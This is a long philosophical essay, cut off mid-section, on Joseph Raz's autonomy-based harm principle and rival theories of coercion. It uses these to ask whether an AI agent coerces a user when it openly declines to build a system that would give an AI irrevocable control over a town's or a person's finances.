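# Raz's harm principle and whether an AI's refusal to help is coercion

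## What does Raz mean by autonomy, and which AI refusals are in question?

Joseph Raz (1939–2022) was a legal and political philosopher who taught at Oxford and later also at Columbia. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he defended a liberalism based on personal autonomy, the ideal of people shaping their own lives. In his view, a government may do a great deal to help people live autonomously, and it may act on judgements about which ways of living are good, but it may coerce people only to prevent harm. This limit is Raz's version of the harm principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* traces to John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century.

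Raz had governments in mind, but a similar-looking question now arises about AI systems that carry out work for people and sometimes decline to do it. Suppose someone asks such a system to put an AI in charge of something permanently, with no way to take the power back, and the system refuses. This can look like coercion, because a person has decided how to run things and the system will not carry out the decision. It can also look like only declining to help. If it is coercion, and if Raz's principle applies to AI systems or the companies behind them at all, then only the prevention of harm could justify it. To settle this, we first need to understand Raz's idea of autonomy, because he explains what is wrong with coercion largely by its effect on a person's autonomy.

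### Part author of a life

Raz describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". In *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, Burra (2016) takes this phrase as the core of Raz's view. Authorship is only partial because nobody chooses their parents or their first language, and Raz asks only that people control their lives to some degree, through successive decisions.

Raz applies the ideal of autonomy primarily to a whole life, and only secondarily to single choices. He judges whether a life is autonomous by how it came to be what it is and by what else it might have been. Two women could run the same kind of bakery, one because she weighed it against other work and wanted it, the other because her family never let her consider anything else. Although their lives look alike from outside, only the first woman had much part in shaping hers.

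Raz also distinguishes autonomy as an achievement (having shaped one's life) from autonomy as a capacity (being in a position to shape it). He thinks the capacity is valuable only because using it is valuable. Burra points out that this reverses the priorities of someone who equates autonomy with a set of rights. The rights theorist asks only that the conditions for an autonomous life be in place, whatever the person then does with them, while Raz values those conditions because they make such a life possible.

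### The three conditions

Those conditions are suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Raz says little about the mental abilities, which are competent reasoning, planning, and some self-awareness. He says far more about options, which he illustrates with two invented characters. Polanowska-Sygulska (2025) describes them in some detail in *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II*.

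Neither the Man in the Pit nor the Hounded Woman can lead an autonomous life. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will spend the rest of his life there. He has what he needs to survive, but his only choices are trivial ones with brief effects, such as whether to scratch the left side of his nose or the right. The Hounded Woman shares a desert island with a carnivorous beast that hunts her. A wrong choice will kill her, so she uses all her strength and intelligence to stay alive and can think of nothing else.

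Counting a person's options therefore doesn't establish whether they have enough. Burra draws several tests from Raz's discussion. A person should have choices with long and pervasive consequences, such as a career or friends, as well as small everyday ones. The options should be varied enough for the person to exercise, over a lifetime, the capacities that human beings have an innate drive to use, such as moving about, imagining things and occupying the mind. And the need to protect the life they already have should not dominate their choices. Raz's example for this last test is a pianist who is threatened with having his fingers broken unless he complies. His options have become inadequate, even if he could live well enough without the piano.

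A person can have too few options without anyone being at fault. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall supposes that the man fell into the pit through bad luck, not because anyone pushed or tricked him, and observes that he still cannot lead his life on his own terms. So autonomy requires more than a sound mind and freedom from interference.

Raz's independence condition requires that no one subject a person's will to their own through coercion or manipulation. Suppose two people face the same choices, one because of natural conditions and the other because someone deliberately interfered with his life. On Burra's reading of Raz, the interference always invades the second person's autonomy, while the natural conditions need not invade the first's. Manipulation can also invade autonomy without removing any options. Raz concludes that independence does not reduce to the other conditions, and that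 autonomy is "in part a social ideal" (quoted by Penner in *Taking Raz Seriously*). *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) finds his account deeply relational, perhaps more so than other readers have appreciated. But *The Morality of Freedom* gives independence only a couple of pages, and applying the condition to a new kind of case requires a fuller theory of coercion and manipulation than those pages contain.

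Polanowska-Sygulska concludes that Raz's refined discussion of autonomy now looks anachronistic in light of Shoshana Zuboff's account of surveillance capitalism, in which a few technology companies gather data on behaviour to predict and steer it. This seems half right. If companies do steer people in the way Zuboff describes, they are violating the independence condition, but widespread violation of an ideal does not refute it. Her point has more force against Raz's separate claim that autonomy especially suits modern industrial societies. Penner quotes him as holding that people in an environment that supports autonomy can prosper only by being autonomous. If many people now do well enough by following a platform's cues, that claim is weaker than it was in 1986.

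### Perfectionism, and autonomy in pursuit of the good

Perfectionism in political philosophy is the view that a government may act on judgements about which ways of living are good. Many liberals reject it because they think the state should stay neutral about such things. Raz accepted the view. But Finnis, who taught seminars with him for many years, reports in the memoir *Joseph Raz* (2025) that Raz eventually rejected the labels textbooks had given him, including "perfectionism".

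His version is mild in one respect, because he thinks that there are many good lives and often no correct ranking of them. A life of contemplation and a life of action can both go well, and each realises values that the other cannot. According to Raz (1986), in the chapter *Freedom and Autonomy*, a government should use non-coercive means to maintain the background conditions that give people a plurality of worthwhile options, rather than push everyone towards one way of living.

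Penner quotes Raz's claim that "Autonomy is valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". On this view, a thoroughly wicked life can still be autonomous, but its autonomy adds no value to it. Burra gives the example of the freedom to be cruel to animals. Any theory of liberty has to explain why religious freedom matters and this freedom does not. Raz can answer that the option to be cruel contributes nothing to a valuable autonomous life, so removing it deprives a person of nothing morally important.

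Critics dispute Raz's strict view that losing a bad option does not matter to a person's autonomy. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls this view too strong, and Wall argues that some people may need access to options that are immoral in some respects to have an adequate range. If permanently handing power to an AI is a bad option, losing it through an AI's refusal would not matter to anyone's autonomy on Raz's view, but it might on the critics' view.

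### Handing over work and handing over control

An AI system refuses when it declines to do all or part of what a user asks. For example, a chatbot may decline to write malware or to imitate a living person. Most refusals have nothing to do with who controls what, and they are not at issue here.

The refusals at issue come mainly from AI agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a system that answers a question and stops from an agent, which picks its own intermediate steps, acts, looks at the result, and continues without approval at each stage. An agent can build software, connect it to a bank account and set it running, so its refusal can hold up a whole project and not just a paragraph of text.

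Writers on AI also call this latitude "autonomy". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats it as a matter of engineering and deployment, meaning how far a system can choose and carry out actions with limited human intervention. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) uses the word in much the same way, and counts an AI as fully autonomous when it makes its own decisions without responsible human oversight. Neither paper's sense involves being part author of one's own life, as Raz's does. An AI's autonomy and a person's can increase together, as when a person lets an agent handle her invoices and spends the hours she saves on work she cares about. From here on, "autonomy" without qualification means Raz's ideal, which applies to people.

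That invoice arrangement is ordinary delegation. According to the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), when people delegate carefully to an AI, the transfer of decisions is explicitly defined, intended, and not secret, and they keep the means to supervise the system, step in, and switch off all or part of it. A person who delegates on these terms still has control, even if she rarely uses it.

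A control-surrendering request is a request that an AI carry out a step by which people give up, wholly or largely irreversibly, their power to direct or correct some activity. It differs from delegation, in which people can take the power back, however much they hand over. If a town let an agent approve every payment it makes, this would still be delegation as long as the council could end the arrangement by a vote. The distinction does not depend on how good the AI is either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns against confusing the freedom that people grant a system with how reliably the system uses it, and an agent with a flawless record could still hold power that nobody can withdraw.

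Irreversibility alone is not enough either. If an agent sends a payment that the bank cannot reverse, the people in charge lose that money but still control the activity, because they can stop the next payment.

The definition includes the words "or largely" because the boundary between delegation and surrender is not sharp. A town might have a payments system with a working off switch, but have dismissed everyone who knew how to pay its staff by hand. This is formally delegation, since the council could still turn the system off. But it is getting close to surrender, because the council would then miss the payroll and pensions for months, and so it probably never will.

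### The town treasurer

The later arguments can be tested against one example. The treasurer of a small town asks an AI agent to build a new payments system. In her design, the AI approves all of the town's spending, and nobody in the town government, including the treasurer, the mayor and the council, can revoke its power. Past officials have steered contracts to their friends, and she wants a system that no future official can manipulate. The agent declines and tells her openly that it will not build a system without a way to revoke the AI's power. It does not threaten her, lock her out of the existing accounts, report her to anyone or take any other action.

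In the private variant, a man asks an AI agent to take over his own finances on the same terms. The agent would decide everything he spends, saves and invests, and he would have no way to take the decisions back. He knows he is bad with money and wants the matter settled for good. The agent refuses in the same way.

The man would bind only himself, while the treasurer would bind other people. She has power over spending only because the town gave it to her with the office, and her design would take it away from her successors and from the residents they answer to, none of whom asked for this.

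Whether his choice is an exercise of his autonomy that the agent ought to respect depends on what makes a life autonomous. Wall distinguishes two ideas. On the first, a life is autonomous if the person freely chose it, even if they chose to stop choosing. On the second, living autonomously means making one's own decisions on an ongoing basis. Wall introduces the contrast through Mill, who regarded polygamous marriage in the Mormon church as a kind of slavery for women while granting that they entered it freely. Wall adopts the second idea because he counts autonomy as part of a person's well-being, and someone who chooses to give it up still suffers its loss later. Raz's description of successive decisions throughout a life also suggests the second idea.

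The idea that autonomy is ongoing does not rule out binding commitments such as marriages and promises. In a passage that Penner quotes, Raz compares promises to decisions, since both open up some options by closing others. Wall distinguishes egalitarian marriages from the marriages that troubled Mill on the ground that only the latter leave their participants without sufficient options. That test does not quickly settle the case of the man and his money, because finances are only one part of a life but a great many other parts depend on them.

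People could describe the agent's refusal in three ways. One is as coercion, which means getting someone to act, or not to act, by a threat that leaves them no reasonable alternative. Someone who favours this description will point out that the treasurer had made up her mind and that the refusal stops her, especially if every other capable agent on the market would refuse too.

Another description is non-assistance, which means declining to help someone without obstructing, threatening or misleading them. The agent is then like a locksmith who refuses to fit a lock that has no key. The treasurer can still do everything she could do before she asked, and she can look for a programmer who will do the job.

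The remaining candidate is manipulation, which is influence that distorts how a person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. The agent will build payments systems that officials can revoke but refuses to build ones they can't, so the revocable design is easier for the treasurer to get. If the company that trained the agent meant to steer her toward that design, a critic could say that it manipulated her options by making one harder to get than the other.

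## Why may a state promote autonomy but coerce only to prevent harm?

If a government may act on judgements about which ways of living are good, it would seem free to ban the bad ones. Legal moralists roughly agree. They hold that the wrongness of an act is itself a reason to prohibit it by law, although privacy, liberty or the cost of enforcement can outweigh that reason. Patrick Devlin, an English judge who defended legal moralism in the 1960s, denied that any area of morality is in principle outside the law's scope.

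In a 1989 article, "Facing Up", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz finds "no fundamental principled inhibition on governments acting for any moral reason". Yet he rejects legal moralism and defends a harm principle, which is usually meant to keep certain moral reasons out of the law. He reconciles these positions by letting governments pursue any moral goal but restricting the means they may use.

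### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument of *The Morality of Freedom* is this:

1. A government may pursue any sound moral goal. If something is good, that is a reason to do something about it, for governments as for anyone else.
2. In a society whose culture respects autonomy, a government's main duty is to see that everyone can live autonomously.
3. This duty requires a government to act as well as to hold back. It has to help people develop the mental abilities they need, secure an adequate range of worthwhile options for them, and protect their independence.
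4. A good goal does not make every means of pursuing it acceptable.
5. Coercion is a means that attacks autonomy itself. It subjects one person's will to another's, and the penalties behind it take away options that have nothing to do with the conduct they punish.
6. Only a gain in autonomy can make up for this loss. Preventing harm brings such a gain, because to harm people is to damage their prospects for an autonomous life. Suppressing an immoral but harmless activity does not.
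7. So a government may coerce people only to prevent harm.

The conclusion is the autonomy-based harm principle. It depends on a theory of what coercion is, which the argument mostly takes for granted.

The word "sound" in the opening premise separates Raz's view from Devlin's. Devlin thought that lawmakers should enforce whatever moral beliefs their society deeply holds, true or not. Raz thinks that morality depends on reasons and that a whole society can be mistaken about it. A government that bans a worthwhile way of life because most people find it disgusting has no moral reason for the ban, so the ban is unjustified regardless of any limits on coercion.

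Raz also has to explain why a government should hold back even when a ban would work with tolerable side effects. The familiar practical objections are not enough, because legal moralists accept that a ban may be too burdensome, push an activity underground, or destroy something good that people do alongside something bad. Devlin himself observed that illegal abortions were dangerous largely because the law left them to unskilled practitioners. Raz's explanation depends on a particular idea of harm.

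### Harm as diminished prospects

Raz writes that "To harm a person is to diminish his prospects, to affect adversely his possibilities". He counts it as harm to deprive people of opportunities or the ability to use them, and to frustrate projects and relationships they have already taken up. If someone burns down a baker's shop, the harm on this account lies mainly in what she can no longer do. She can't open in the morning, and the business she spent ten years building may never recover.

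John Stuart Mill never defined harm in general terms. He relied on examples and on his readers' grasp of the word, though he often wrote of damage to people's interests. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher who defended a version of Mill's principle in the 1980s, built on this by defining a harm as a setback to someone's interests that results from another person's wrongful conduct. A tennis professional who loses a match suffers a setback, but her opponent did nothing wrong, so she has not suffered a harm that could concern the law.

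Feinberg's definition leaves open what a person's interests are. They might consist in pleasure, or in getting what one wants, or in having certain things that are good for anyone. Raz's definition is more specific because it ties harm to one value, autonomy. The three philosophers also disagree about when the law may coerce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

| | What harm is | To prevent harm to others? | To prevent offence? | To prevent harm to oneself? | To prevent harmless immorality? |
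|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | No general definition; often damage to interests | Yes | No | No | No |
| Feinberg | A wrongful setback to interests | Yes | Yes, if serious | No | No |
| Raz | Damage to a person's prospects for an autonomous life | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |

Raz and Mill differ most in practice over harm to oneself. Suppose a driver who won't wear a seat belt endangers only herself. Mill's principle rules out fining her, but Raz's can allow it, since a serious injury would close off much of her life and wearing the belt is a minor inconvenience. Raz holds that a theory which values autonomy highly can justify restricting someone's autonomy for the sake of the greater autonomy of other people, "or even of that person himself in the future". He writes of his own "ready embrace of various paternalistic measures" and calls it senseless to draw a general conclusion for or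 against paternalism.

If the man who wants an AI to run his finances permanently replied to a state's objection by saying that he risks nobody but himself, Mill would accept that answer. On Raz's view, the state could still have a case, but it would have to show that the arrangement harms the man and that stopping him would protect more of his autonomy than it would take away.

Defining harm in terms of autonomy leaves out pain that seems harmful even though it doesn't reduce a person's options. Animals are not autonomous on any standard account, and some people with severe mental disorders lack the capacity for autonomy, but cruelty plainly harms them. H. L. A. Hart, the legal philosopher who defended his own harm principle against Devlin, appealed to suffering to explain why the law should forbid cruelty to animals, and Raz could add suffering to his definition of harm. But the law would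 then sometimes coerce people without any gain in autonomy, so Raz would need another explanation of why preventing suffering can justify coercion while preventing immorality cannot.

### Subsidies, schools and taxes

Raz thinks a government may create valuable opportunities and "eliminate repugnant" ones, provided it does not use coercion against repugnant opportunities that are harmless. It can fund orchestras, parks and schools, and it can withhold support from pastimes it considers worthless. It can also create options by recognising them. Burra explains Raz's point that some options exist only within a social framework. Two people can live together without anyone's help, but they can't be married unless their society has an institution of marriage. By maintaining such institutions, a government gives people a choice they could not have created themselves, without having to force anyone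 to take it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives the legal theorist Robert Summers's list of legal techniques other than coercion, which includes rewards, publicity, public signs, education and grants with strings attached. For example, a national government that wanted towns to keep control of their own money could pay for payments software that officials can shut down, train treasurers to use it, and publish warnings about systems that nobody can revoke. But the government would need to show that the treasurer's design harms someone before forbidding it and fining any town that installed it.

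But most of these measures cost money, which governments raise through compulsory taxes. Raz agrees that taxation is coercive, and in "Facing Up" he accepts it only so far as it serves "the promotion and protection of autonomy for all". This seems at first to break his harm principle, because promoting autonomy is different from preventing harm to it.

Raz's answer depends on an unusual claim about harm, which Tahzib examines closely in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. Raz thinks we can harm people by failing in a duty to improve their situation, because this leaves them worse off than they should be, even if they are no worse off than they were. If a government owes a child an education but never builds a school in her district, it harms her, even though her situation hasn't changed. A tax that pays for the school prevents this harm and therefore meets the harm principle.

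Taxation of this kind also does not force a way of life on anybody. A taxpayer who dislikes opera has to help pay for the opera house, but she does not have to go. The argument is weaker, however, if everyone in a city already has an adequate range of options. A tax to fund one more opera house would then not obviously prevent any harm, and Raz would need to show that the government still owes its citizens something they lack.

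Tahzib objects that the concept of harm adds very little to this reasoning. Raz first decides what a government owes people, and then describes a failure to provide it as harm. Defenders of different theories could do the same. Someone who believed that governments owe people protection from their own weakness of will could say that a state without seat-belt laws harms its citizens. A medieval inquisitor who believed that rulers owe their subjects eternal salvation could say that tolerating heresy harms them. Tahzib suggests excluding the inquisitor by requiring the underlying theory to be minimally plausible, but concludes that the harm principle is then hardly more than shorthand for a theory of justice.

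Raz had already conceded much of this. He calls harm a normative concept that gets its specific meaning from a moral theory, and he says that without such a theory the harm principle would lead to no conclusions about policy. This is less of a problem for him than for someone who hoped to settle moral disagreements by looking for injuries, because he was already defending a theory of autonomy. But it means that a description of an act's effects will not always show whether the act is harmful. To know whether the residents of the treasurer's town would be harmed, one might need to know what their officials owe them as well as what they would lose.

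### Are penalties indiscriminate?

Raz gives two reasons for singling out coercion. One is that coercion by criminal penalties is "a global and indiscriminate invasion of autonomy". Prison is the clearest example. A thief who goes to prison loses the opportunity to steal, but he also loses his job, his privacy and most of his time with his children. The legal philosopher Richard Lippke adds that prison bureaucracies control inmates to a degree he compares to the subservience of youth.

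Many penalties do much less damage. The 2006 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Jermaine Pennant, an English footballer convicted of drink-driving, who had to wear an electronic tag as part of his sentence. He played a match in England's top division with the tag padded under his sock. He plainly still had an adequate range of worthwhile options, as do most people who pay a fine or do community service.

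Raz grants that some kinds of coercion are less severe than others, but replies that they are all fairly indiscriminate "at least in this world", because there is no practical way to restrict someone's repugnant choices without interfering with their other choices. He is right that penalties are imprecise. A hundred-pound fine for illegal gambling takes money that the gambler could have spent on more gambling, on books or on a train ticket to see his mother. But it does not follow that the fine seriously damages his autonomy, and Raz must show that it does if he is to distinguish ordinary fines from other things that governments do.

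Comparing coercion with taxation makes Raz's position harder to defend. The philosopher Robert Adams thought it wrong to impose serious criminal penalties on people who use tobacco, but appropriate to discourage them by taxing it. In an example from the 2006 entry, a state abolishes a heavy tobacco tax and makes smoking an offence. The fines are small and carry about as much stigma as a parking ticket, and even the most persistent offender pays less in a year than smokers used to pay in tax. The criminal law therefore leaves smokers with more money and more options than the tax did. If coercion needed special justification because it damages people's options, the tax would need more justification than the criminal ban.

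The same goes for taxation in general. A reasonably progressive tax leaves people with plenty of worthwhile options. Raz still says the harm principle governs it, so he cannot be relying only on the damage coercion does to a person's options.

One response, which the 2006 entry considers, is to treat the principle as a limit only on imprisonment, with a weaker rule of caution for fines, electronic tags and other light sanctions. This would be a sensible policy, but the principle would no longer be a general limit on the law. Even if the principle covers only prison, the argument for it is incomplete. If imprisonment devastates a person's life, a government needs a very strong reason to imprison anyone, but it doesn't follow that the reason must be the prevention of harm. A legal moralist can agree that the reason must be very strong and say that some harmless wrongs are serious enough to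 provide it.

An AI agent's refusal is far more targeted than a criminal penalty. When the agent declines to build the irrevocable payments system, it withholds help with one design and leaves the treasurer's money, job and existing accounts alone. If the refusal wrongs her, it does not do so by restricting her options in general.

### Does coercion always insult?

Raz's other reason for singling out coercion is that it violates a person's independence and expresses domination and "an attitude of disrespect" towards that person. This could explain what is wrong with coercion even when the person loses very little. A slave who has worthwhile work, and who would choose to do exactly what his owner commands, has lost no option that he wants. But he still lives under another person's will, and for Raz this is enough to make him not autonomous.

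Raz traces the disrespect to the usual effects of coercion and manipulation, which reduce people's options or distort their decisions. Because they usually do this, a social convention has given both a symbolic meaning. They express disregard or even contempt whatever their actual effect on the person, so even a trivial fine can be an insult. The convention has exceptions, such as dragging a pedestrian out of the path of a car. It may also differ between places. Burra mentions Raz's example of the right to vote, which has more symbolic importance in some countries than in others.

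The 2006 Stanford entry raises two difficulties for an argument from convention: what moral authority the convention has, and how anyone can tell an exception from an ordinary case. The convention does not seem to settle whether a government that fines smokers a trivial amount for their own good is insulting them or doing something closer to pulling them out of the road.

Gerald Dworkin, a philosopher known for his work on paternalism, questions whether coercion insults the person coerced. He argues that when the law coerces someone because of immoral behaviour, it may show disrespect for the conduct but not the person. This seems true of some laws, though it will be little comfort to people when the banned conduct is central to their lives. A law against a religion's rites, for example, does not leave believers feeling that the state respects them and disapproves only of the rites.

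A more serious problem is that the insult does not seem to depend on harm. If coercing someone expresses domination, it should do so whether he is a thief or harmlessly immoral, yet Raz needs the disrespect to rule out coercion only in the second case. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen makes a similar argument about symbolism, but to support punishment. He holds that certain acts have come to symbolise contempt for human dignity, and that the law may punish them even when a particular instance does no harm. His example is *State v Brown*, in which a man beat his wife when she drank because she had asked him to, hoping to cure her alcoholism. Dan-Cohen thinks the conviction was right even if she freely consented and might have benefited. If symbolic meanings can count against coercion, it is hard to see why they can't also count in favour of it, even where there is no harm.

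One of Raz's remarks seems to weaken his position further. According to Burra, Raz holds that coercion by an ideal liberal state, whose public morality is committed to protecting personal autonomy, would not insult people's autonomy. If so, coercion is not inherently insulting, and a good enough state could use it without disrespect.

But the remark also suggests how Raz might distinguish the thief from the harmless wrongdoer. On this reading, whether coercion insults someone depends on the reason for it. An ideal state's coercion doesn't insult, because it serves everyone's autonomy, including that of the person coerced. When the state stops a thief, it enforces a rule that protects his own plans and possessions as much as his victim's. It can't justify punishing a harmless vice in this way.

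That would answer the objection but weaken the argument. If coercion is insulting only when it lacks the right kind of reason, we need to know which reasons are the right kind before we can tell whether anyone has been insulted. Raz then can't use the insult to prove that protecting autonomy is the only good enough reason, and has to establish that in some other way.

### George's objection

Robert George, a defender of natural law theory, concluded in *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) that Raz's perfectionism cannot rule out coercive laws against immorality in principle. The difficulty comes from Raz's own beliefs that governments may act for any sound moral reason, that autonomy has value only in pursuit of the good, and that people lose nothing morally important when they lose an evil option. If all three are true, it is unclear why a government shouldn't use the law to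 remove such an option when it can do so without much collateral damage.

The best reply compares the autonomy that coercion takes away with the autonomy it protects. The 2006 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes this argument to Raz and calls it the asymmetry argument. When the state stops a fraudster, it restricts his autonomy but protects the savings and plans of the people he would have cheated, so autonomy can increase overall. A man who privately gloats over his neighbours' misfortunes has a vice, and he would lose nothing of value by giving it up. But punishing him would reduce his autonomy without increasing anyone else's. Since the state's main duty is to protect autonomy, it should not punish him.

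The 2006 entry questions whether the two kinds of case are so distinct. It assumes for the sake of argument that gambling for large stakes is worthless, but notes that its availability may still draw people away from their families, their jobs and everything else they care about. Removing it might then help them lead autonomous lives. The entry concludes that coercion against harmless immorality could sometimes increase autonomy, which would defeat the asymmetry argument.

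Raz has a good answer to this example. If gambling damages people's prospects in the way described, it is harmful by his definition. A law against it would aim to prevent harm, perhaps harm that gamblers do to themselves, which his principle already allows. But this answer defends the principle by making it permit more coercion. Legal moralists have often wanted to ban gambling and drugs, and under Raz's principle they could often make their case by showing how these activities narrow people's lives.

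This still leaves vices like private gloating, which narrow nobody's life. For these, the asymmetry argument works only if autonomy is the only value, and Raz believes there are many. A small fine takes away little autonomy, and if it reliably turned someone away from a degrading habit, the improvement in his character might be worth more than the money. Raz says that a moral theory which values autonomy highly "will not tolerate coercion for other reasons", but one can value autonomy highly and still give up a little of it for something else. To rule this out, he would need the further premise that no other value can ever justify a loss of autonomy through coercion, which is very nearly the conclusion he set out to prove.

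George therefore seems to be right that the harm principle does not strictly follow from Raz's premises. They do support a strong presumption against punishing harmless immorality, strongest where the penalty is prison. Raz could add that a person who gives up a vice only for fear of a fine has not chosen anything better, so the improvement is smaller than it looks. Michael Moore, a leading contemporary legal moralist, accepts a similar point. He thinks there is always some reason against legal coercion, partly because it makes people less likely to do the right thing by their own choice. He remains a legal moralist because he thinks the wrongness of what people do sometimes outweighs this reason.

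## What makes one person's treatment of another coercive?

Raz's harm principle restricts only a government's coercive methods, so its reach depends on which methods are coercive. A robber who says "your money or your life" coerces his victim on almost any theory. Philosophers disagree about whether people coerce others when they threaten to do something they have a right to do, or when they threaten only to withhold something. An AI's refusal to help is closest to the second case.

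Before the 1960s, philosophers mostly thought of coercion as force and punishment, with the state as the main example. In his 1969 article "Coercion", the American philosopher Robert Nozick set force aside and asked how one person can use a threat to get another to choose something. Most later accounts, including Raz's, start from his.

### Threats that justify giving in

In an example that Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, adapts from earlier writers, Smith demands $50 from Jones and says he will smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer if he refuses. Applied to this example, Raz's conditions in *The Morality of Freedom* are that Smith coerces Jones only if:

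1. Smith tells Jones that he will bring about some consequence if Jones keeps the money.
2. Smith says this to get Jones to pay, and means Jones to realise it.
3. The consequence gives Jones a weighty reason to pay.
4. Jones thinks that Smith will probably carry out the threat, and that this would leave him worse off.
5. Jones pays.
6. Jones pays at least partly to avoid the consequence.
7. The threat justifies or excuses what Jones does.

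Nozick's own list, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives in simplified form, has much the same conditions except for the requirement of justification or excuse. On both lists, Smith does not coerce Jones if Jones refuses and loses the car, or if Jones thinks the sledgehammer is made of foam and pays out of pity. Most theorists accept that coercion has to succeed. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond does not, because he thinks of coercion as a technique, which Smith uses whether or not Jones gives in.

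Raz's extra requirement matters when someone gives in too easily. Kiener, in *Coercion*, gives the example of a threat to trample a man's flowers unless he kills someone. If the man cares enough about his flowers to kill for them, the case could meet all of Nozick's conditions. But nobody would accept "they were going to trample my flowers" as a defence, so on Raz's account he wasn't coerced.

As Burra explains, Raz thinks people have an excuse for what they do to preserve the life they already have, unless that life is immoral or not worth having. Raz calls the things someone needs to carry on with that life "personal needs". He gives the example of a pianist whose fingers someone threatens to break. The pianist's hands are a personal need, so if the threat is meant to make him hide a stolen painting, he has an excuse for hiding it.

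A threat can also coerce without endangering a personal need if it is bad enough to justify giving in to it. Suppose the gangster threatens to wreck the pianist's car unless he plays Chopin instead of Liszt. The pianist could continue his career without the car, but he'd be justified in changing the programme. So how serious a threat has to be to be coercive depends on what the person making it demands.

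This requirement has an odd result. Suppose the gangster threatens to break the pianist's fingers unless he murders a rival, and the pianist does it. The threat doesn't justify the murder and probably doesn't excuse it, so on Raz's conditions the gangster has not coerced him. Yet the gangster has subjected the pianist's will to his own at least as thoroughly as when he wanted the pianist to hide a painting. Raz's requirement seems better suited to deciding whether to blame the pianist than to describing what the gangster did to him.

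### Worse off than what?

Raz and Nozick both hold that coercion requires a threat, which, unlike an offer, proposes to make someone worse off. But a salesman who says "no holiday unless you pay" also attaches an unwelcome consequence to keeping one's money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a pharmaceutical company could say "your money or your life" as accurately as a robber could.

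Nozick distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with a baseline, meaning how things would go for the person without it. Kiener distinguishes a statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, from a moral baseline, which is what morality requires. In a robbery, the two baselines are usually the same, since people normally keep both their money and their lives, and they ought to.

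The baselines can disagree about a bribe. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, describes a publicly funded pharmacist whose job is to dispense a medicine for free, and who demands $50 from a patient who urgently needs it. Suppose he has demanded this from everybody for years. To classify his proposal, take the outcome that the patient likes less, in which she keeps her $50 and goes home without the medicine, and compare it with each baseline:

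- **Statistical baseline.** People who don't pay this pharmacist normally go home without medicine. Refusing would leave the patient no worse off than she could expect to be, so his proposal is an offer.
- **Moral baseline.** The patient is entitled to the medicine and to her $50. Refusing would leave her without medicine that she has a right to, so his proposal is a threat.

If he had always dispensed the medicine for free until that morning, the proposal would be a threat under both baselines. If he were a private pharmacist charging a reasonable price, it would be an offer under both. In each case the patient has the same choice, which is to pay $50 or go without the medicine.

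Under the statistical baseline, someone can turn a threat into an offer by making it often enough. Nozick illustrated this problem with a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is plainly a threat, even though it is an offer compared with the slave's usual mornings. Nozick therefore proposed that when the baselines disagree, we should use whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the morally required course of events, so the owner is threatening him.

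The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines disagree, and proposed that they set the baseline in every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, so under his proposal an electricity company would be threatening its customers whenever it warned them to pay their bills.

### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer, whose *Coercion* (1987) became the standard work on the subject, preferred a moral baseline throughout. He held that a proposal coerces only if it passes two tests. Under the proposal, refusing must leave the person worse off than he has a right to be, and he must have no reasonable alternative to giving in.

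Both tests require moral judgement. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable alternative to signing a contract, but we might not accept the same threat as a reason to commit murder. This judgement is close to Raz's requirement that the threat justify or excuse the act. Wertheimer's test of the proposal depends on what the person making the threat has a right to do, which is not part of Raz's conditions.

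That addition makes Wertheimer's account a poor fit for Raz's harm principle. Garnett imagines a man who often drinks and drives until the government passes a law against it with a fair penalty. He obeys the law only to avoid punishment. Since he has no right to escape a fair penalty, on Wertheimer's view the government doesn't coerce him. Raz's principle is supposed to justify the law as coercion that prevents harm, which it can't do if the law doesn't coerce him.

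Laws against harmless vices pose a bigger problem for Wertheimer's account. To know whether such a law coerces anyone, he would first need to know whether people have a right that the state not punish harmless vices, which is much the same question Raz's principle was supposed to answer. Raz therefore needs an account on which both just and unjust laws can coerce people. His own conditions allow this because they concern whether the threat justifies a person in obeying, not whether the government may punish that person.

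### Coercion as enforcement

Anderson thinks that Nozick sent philosophers in the wrong direction by treating coercion as pressure on someone's will. In the older tradition that Anderson wants to revive, coercion is something powerful people and institutions do. They have or acquire the power to stop others from doing a wide range of things, and they use it to constrain what those people can do. They may do this by threats, but also directly, by handcuffing people or locking them up.

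Anderson argues that Nozick's approach takes this power for granted. Why doesn't Jones just put his car in the garage, take the sledgehammer away, or call the police? And why would Smith smash the car once Jones had refused, when he would gain nothing and might be arrested? If Smith's threat is credible, these questions must have answers, and the answers will usually involve how much more powerful Smith is than Jones.

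Bluffing seems to be a counterexample, since a robber with a toy gun coerces his victim without having any such power. Anderson replies that the bluff works only because other robbers have had real guns and used them. He compares the bluffer to a free rider, who benefits from the fear other robbers have created without adding to it. This seems right about robbers, though it means that whether this robber coerces someone depends partly on what other robbers have done.

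The enforcement account handles law better than the others do. On Anderson's view, a law against murder is coercive even if everyone who obeys it would have refrained from murder anyway. Nozick and Raz would count it as coercive only if the penalty deterred someone. Raz's principle concerns what kinds of law a state may make, not how particular citizens respond, so Anderson's account suits it better than Raz's own conditions do.

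It also excludes many threats that put real pressure on people. In 2005, the owners of a rabbit called Toby announced online that they would cook and eat him unless people who objected paid them $50,000. Anderson denies that they coerced anyone. Readers may have felt compelled to pay, but they had no obligation to save Toby, and his owners had no power over them.

### The drug dealer and the lifeguard

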